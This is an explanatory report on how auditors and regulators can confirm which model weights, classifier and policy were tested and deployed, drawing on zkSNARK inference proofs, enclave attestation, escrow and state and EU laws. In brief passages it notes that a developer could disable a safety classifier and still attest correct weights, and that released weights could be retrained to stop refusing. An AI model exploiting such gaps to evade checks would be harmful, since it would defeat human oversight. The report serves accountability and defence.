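There are weights *W* with the published hash, and the model with weights *W* gives *y* for *x*.

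Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the developer ran a cheaper model, its weights would have a different hash, and the developer could not in practice produce a valid proof.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole evaluations. The developer proves that the model gave each answer to the test and publishes the proofs together, so anyone can calculate the score. The weights stay hidden, but the general type of model is revealed. The individual answers are also public, so a competitor could use them to train an imitation. To avoid this, the developer can publish only a second proof, which shows that all the answers are valid and give a certain score. This gets difficult if the scoring is complicated. For M, the developer would also have to prove what the grader did with each reply.

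The same hash can connect the test to later use, because a customer who gets a worrying reply from M can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the tested weights. South and colleagues call a related idea "predict, then prove", in which customers get the reply immediately and the proof follows minutes or hours later. A successful proof covers only that one reply, but random challenges would make it risky for a developer to regularly substitute other weights. Challenges cost money, and South and colleagues suggest that whoever loses the challenge might pay for it.

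In 2024, the method was far too slow for large models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and the key for making proofs was 219 GB. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. A model needs one step for every token it writes, so proving 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each would have taken one machine more than 17 years, although many machines could share the work.

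Later systems are much faster:

- zkLLM, also from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama 2 7B, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes checking only a sampled path through the calculation, which takes milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights on that path, so it gives away a small part of the model.
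- Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all the steps for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents.
- Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token. Solberg, who built the rival system, reports a speed of about 111 tokens per second on one H100.

At Solberg's price, proving 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $64 and take one GPU around 26 hours. As recently as April 2026, the paper on grant evaluation called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so it makes more sense for an audit than for every reply.

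The two newest systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and, if the model samples at random, whether the sampling followed a seed fixed in advance. But it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by his account it normally checks only the one token that follows a stretch of text. It can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

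Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences between runs but changes the model somewhat. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version only 86.3% of the time. On two other models, Solberg found that scores on a knowledge test and a maths test changed by no more than two points. If M's developer proved a refusal rate of 95% for the integer version but sold the usual one, the proof would be about a configuration that customers don't use.

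### Deposit now, reveal later

A developer that doesn't want enclaves or proofs can postpone the check. At release, it publishes a hash of the deployed system and deposits an identical copy with an independent custodian. It also commits to a date or condition for making the copy public, such as when open models match the system on every risk the developer tracks. Once the copy is public, anyone can hash it, rerun the published tests and compare the results with the old transcripts.

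The custodian should hash the files on arrival, because otherwise nobody would discover until years later that the developer had deposited the wrong ones. The deposit must include the rest of M's configuration as well as the weights. Rerunning the model can reproduce the old replies exactly only if the developer originally ran it in a repeatable mode.

The deposited copy doesn't prove what customers used. If M ran in a repeatable mode and customers kept their prompts, seeds and replies, they could check whether the copy gives the same text. A match on long replies would be strong evidence that the same model produced those replies, but not that it produced any others. Without saved replies, the copy shows only that the developer had such a model.

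Releasing the weights is risky because anyone could then run M without its classifier or train it not to refuse. A condition tied to open models limits the harm, but it may not be met for years, if ever, and by then the buyer's question will hardly matter. Letting a regulator test the deposited copy in private would be quicker. The developer could also use zero-knowledge proofs for individual replies until the release.

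### Comparing the methods

| Method | What one must trust | What it covers | Overhead | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt without attestation | The provider | The request and reply, as the provider reports them | One signature per reply | Proposals |
| Hardware attestation | The hardware manufacturer and the audited program | Software in the enclave, and whatever it hashes | 3% to 15% of throughput for an 8B model on one H100 | Commercial services; a prototype for safety tests |
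| Proof of the calculation | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | The model's arithmetic for the replies proved | 41 to 50 times the computing time with Sable | Research software |
| Deposit and later release | The custodian, and the developer's promise to release | The deposited files | Storage, and a slower repeatable mode | An idea |

None of these methods automatically covers everything that can change a result. For example, M's safety classifier may run on a separate server that screens requests before they reach the enclave. The developer could then switch the classifier off and still attest to the right weights. For a safety result, the classifier and its threshold therefore have to be inside the enclave and in the reference manifest. A proof of the model's arithmetic has the same gap unless the developer also proves what the classifier did.

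External tools are harder to include. If M searches the web before answering, the enclave can record the query and a hash of what came back, but it can't show that the search engine would give the same results tomorrow, or that they were accurate. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version of his receipt could have separate hashes for the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. An auditor could check these hashes only against saved copies, so a provider that wants its agents' results to remain checkable has to store the documents too.

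## What must be recorded for regulators and auditors?

The records a developer must legally keep depend on where it operates. As of December 2026, the EU and California have rules in force for developers of the largest models, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws don't require a hash or a trusted timestamp for a safety framework or a release report. The EU's standard documentation form mentions a hash, but only as an example of evidence that a provider may have.

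### The EU's documentation form

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, as Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

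In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that gives providers one way to show compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) notes that following it is voluntary, and the Code itself warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers who sign up can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which asks for several things that help to pin a model:

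- the form's own version number and the date of its last update
- a unique identifier for the model, with the names of its publicly available versions
- the dates of the model's first release and of its release on the EU market
- the name, and if necessary the version, of any earlier general-purpose model that the provider modified to make this one
- evidence of the model's authenticity, "where available"

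The form's suggested evidence for the last item is a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or the service's address if it hosts the model. For a hosted model, the address adds little information beyond the model's name. A provider can complete the form without a hash. The form marks this evidence for the authorities, not for companies that build products on the model, although those companies could compare a hash with the files they run.

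The form covers only the model and has no field for a system prompt, a safety classifier or an evaluation result. The provider can link to its acceptable use policy or attach a copy, but only a copy preserves the wording. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives the information meant for it only if it asks. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and may ask only for what it strictly needs.

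Providers that follow the Code must keep the documentation for ten years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. This presumably includes earlier editions, since the form has its own version number. Providers must produce a new edition when the information changes, for example when M's developer releases another public version of M. The Code's separate safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

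### What California requires after a change

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US state law on frontier AI safety. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish and comply with a safety framework. An outdated copy of the framework can therefore cause a regulator to misjudge whether a developer broke the law.

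Changes to the framework and changes to a model have different consequences:

- After a "material modification" to its framework, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
- When any frontier developer releases a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, it has to publish a transparency report no later than the release.

A developer must justify a change to its framework, but for a modified model it must publish a report, which need not justify the modification. Ristea and Mavroudis merge these two rules when they write that developers must disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to AI systems.

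Developers have a lot of room to interpret both rules. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". Anthropic, for example, called its May 2025 change minor, although the change reduced the range of attackers that a security standard had to withstand. For models, developers must explain in the framework how they decide that a modification is substantial. If M's developer counted only new training as substantial, it could switch off the safety classifier without publishing a new report, even though this would lower M's refusal rate from 95% to 89%.

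The 30-day publication period can also mislead readers. Suppose M's release policy is part of the developer's framework, and the board adopted version 2 on 1 March, effective 15 March. The developer must publish it by 31 March if the period starts at adoption, or by 14 April if it starts on the effective date. Section 22757.12 doesn't settle which. Either way, the website could still show version 1 on 20 March, and readers would conclude that M met the policy in force when it went on sale.

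The transparency report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The list doesn't include a version identifier for the model or the framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

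Section 22757.12 also does not require developers to keep old frameworks or reports. They must keep redacted information for five years, but a developer that redacts nothing could replace each old framework with the new one and keep no copy.

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If M's developer announces that M complied, a dated copy of the policy and a signed test record would help show that it had good grounds. This is a practical reason to hash and timestamp both, but not a legal duty.

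### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has several versions. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the article that the first version added. A description of the RAISE Act written in January 2026 may therefore cover rules that no longer exist. For instance, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law leaves out third-party audits, which earlier drafts included.

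New York's final text follows California's almost word for word on frameworks and transparency reports, including the 30 days for publishing a changed framework and the five years for keeping redacted information. New York also creates an office within its financial regulator, which may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it required this, the state could build a dated archive that developers couldn't alter. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, not model versions. A developer that doesn't comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

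Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The rule on transparency reports has no later start date, so it seems to apply from 2027.

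The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

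The annual report doesn't have to state which versions of the framework or the models the auditor examined, which could make it difficult to interpret. Anthropic's policy went through six versions in 2026, from 2.2 to 3.4, so a finding of "substantially complied" might be true of one version and false of another. The retention rule covers the report but not the evidence behind it. If nobody keeps the evidence, an investigator in 2033 could read the auditor's conclusion but not check it.

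| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Version label | Date | Retention | Hash | Trusted timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | In use since 2025, voluntary | Yes, for the model and the form | Last update and release dates | Ten years | Optional example | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Model's release date | Redacted information, five years | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No | Model's release date | Redacted information, five years | No | No |
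| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | No | Model's release date | As in California, plus the full audit report | No | No |

Illinois also requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A developer could easily include the hashes of the model and the framework there, and a program could compare them with the audit report.

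### Guidance for auditors

Voluntary guidance calls for more precise records than these laws require. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to verify that developers sign model weights and checkpoints, keep them under version control and validate them before deployment. An auditor who needs the date should also ask for a timestamp.

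The guidelines also help auditors find versions that a developer has left out. The auditor obtains a list of every model the developer made or modified during the period, then compares it with training logs and deployment systems. This could reveal a second version of M if the developer had put one on sale without listing it. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which may give such guidance some legal weight there.

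FINOS says that a bank or other firm that buys a model should keep an inventory of pinned versions, regularly check that its live systems use them, and log which version contributed to each decision. It links these practices to controls in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. For example, it links choosing a version to controls A.6.2.3 and A.6.2.5, and testing upgrades to A.6.2.6. The links show that pinning can help a firm meet the standard, but not that the standard requires it. FINOS doesn't ask for hashes, and a bank that uses a hosted model can usually log only the model name it called.

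The most ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have auditors examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as individual models. It warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. It therefore recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

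An auditor might make a finding about M valid only while the weights and the classifier have certain hashes, the classifier's threshold is 0.5 and version 1 of the policy applies. Monitoring software could then withdraw the finding on 15 March, when version 2 takes effect. With only an annual audit, customers might rely on the finding for months longer. The auditor has to choose the conditions carefully, because people would soon ignore withdrawals if every corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt caused one.

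Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor gets more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Auditors will probably have to trust at least some of the developer's records in the next few years.

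### Did the release meet the policy in force that day?

Suppose an auditor has to answer this question about M, which went on sale on 20 March. They would need the following documents:

| Check, in order | Documents | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When and where did M go on sale? | Deployment log | The auditor may not know which policy version to apply |
| 2. Which policy was in force? | All policy texts with their hashes, and the board's dated statements | No verdict is possible unless someone else has a reliable copy |
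| 3. Which configuration did customers get? | Signed release manifest, deployment log or hardware attestations | The verdict covers the approved files, but perhaps not the service |
| 4. Did M pass every required test? | Signed test records and the saved replies | The developer has not shown that M complied, though M may be safe |
| 5. Did the testers use the configuration on sale? | Manifests of both, and any signed statement that the result carries over | The result applies only to the tested configuration |
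| 6. Were there other runs? | Register of runs, including cancelled and withdrawn ones | The auditor can't rule out a lucky or withdrawn pass |
| 7. Who approved the release, and why? | Signed decision, with any exceptions and interpretations | The auditor can compare M with the pass mark but can't tell whether the right people approved the release |

The auditor should settle which policy version applies before looking at the score. Otherwise the developer could present the 950 refusals with whichever genuine policy version has a pass mark of 95%. The auditor also has to settle the time zone. If M had gone on sale at 6 p.m. in California on 14 March, it would already have been 15 March in UTC, and the policy would have to specify which date counts.

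M's 950 refusals fell short of the 97% required from 15 March. The board's correction came on 25 March, too late to guide anyone on 20 March. Unless version 2 had a transitional clause, the release did not meet the policy in force on 20 March.

The auditor could stop after the fourth check, but the remaining checks show how serious the problem is. A developer that overlooked a new pass mark and fell short of it by two percentage points needs a better release gate. If the register also shows nine earlier failed runs of M that the developer did not disclose, the auditor has reason to doubt the developer's other results too.

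When a document is missing, the auditor may have to report that they can't determine whether M complied, but they shouldn't treat M as having failed the test. However, if the policy requires a signed test record before release, releasing M without one breaks the policy, even if M would refuse 99% of the requests. If that deviation is material, an Illinois audit report should describe it and include the developer's explanation.

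Other evidence can sometimes fill a gap. An outside tracker may have saved the old policy, and a customer may have kept an email about a model update. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to governance records and interviews with staff, which could help with the seventh check. An employee's memory of why the company approved a release is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, especially if the employee now knows the release was controversial.

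### Confidential files and public hashes

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these documents secret. Publishing the test questions would let anyone train a model to pass, and details of a safety classifier could help people get around it. It's harder to see why a pass mark should be secret. California allows redactions only if they are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

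M's developer could keep the files private and still commit to them:

1. Before the release, it adds a long random string to each confidential file to prevent guessing, lists the files' hashes in a manifest and publishes the root hash with a trusted timestamp.
2. The auditor visits the developer, hashes the files with their own software and confirms that they lead to the published root.
3. The auditor reads the files, carries out the checks and publishes a report that quotes the root.

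Recording a hash of each document suits the Illinois rules, which allow a developer to stop its auditor from copying or removing documents. The auditor can leave without any files and still show later which ones they examined. The developer may also restrict note-taking, so the contract should explicitly allow the auditor to write down the hashes.

The public can then check that the developer committed to its files before the release and that the auditor's report refers to the same commitment. If a second auditor or a court examines the files later, people can also check that the files haven't changed. But outsiders can't tell what the files contain, whether M's servers used them or how carefully the auditor read them. If the secret policy had a pass mark of 50%, the hash and the timestamp would still be valid, and the public would have to trust the auditor to report the low mark.

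The auditor's independence therefore matters a great deal. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids developers from making payment depend on the result, but developers still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want rules that prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways of paying for audits.

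Redaction also makes a signed report harder to verify. If the auditor signs the full report and the developer publishes a copy with some passages blacked out, the two have different hashes, so readers can't tell whether the developer also changed a sentence elsewhere. Illinois officials could face the same problem, because the law gives the state's emergency agency and Attorney General access to the report "with redactions".

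A hash tree, like the one for a model's files, would solve this. Suppose the report has four sections, A, B, C and D, each with a random string added, and the auditor signs the root of their hash tree. To redact section C, the developer publishes A, B and D in full, with their random strings, and gives only the hash of C. Any reader can hash the three visible sections, insert the hash of C and calculate the root. If this matches the signed root, the developer has removed section C and changed nothing else. Readers still can't judge whether section C needed to be secret. Hashing smaller units, such as paragraphs, would let the developer hide less text at a time.

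Publishing hashes also reveals when files change. If the hash of M's safety classifier changes three times in a week, competitors and attackers can guess that the developer is having trouble with it. To avoid this, the developer could publish one root for all its confidential files on a fixed schedule, with new random strings each time, so that the root changes whether or not any file has. An auditor could still check every file, but the public could no longer see that a file had changed and ask for a new test.
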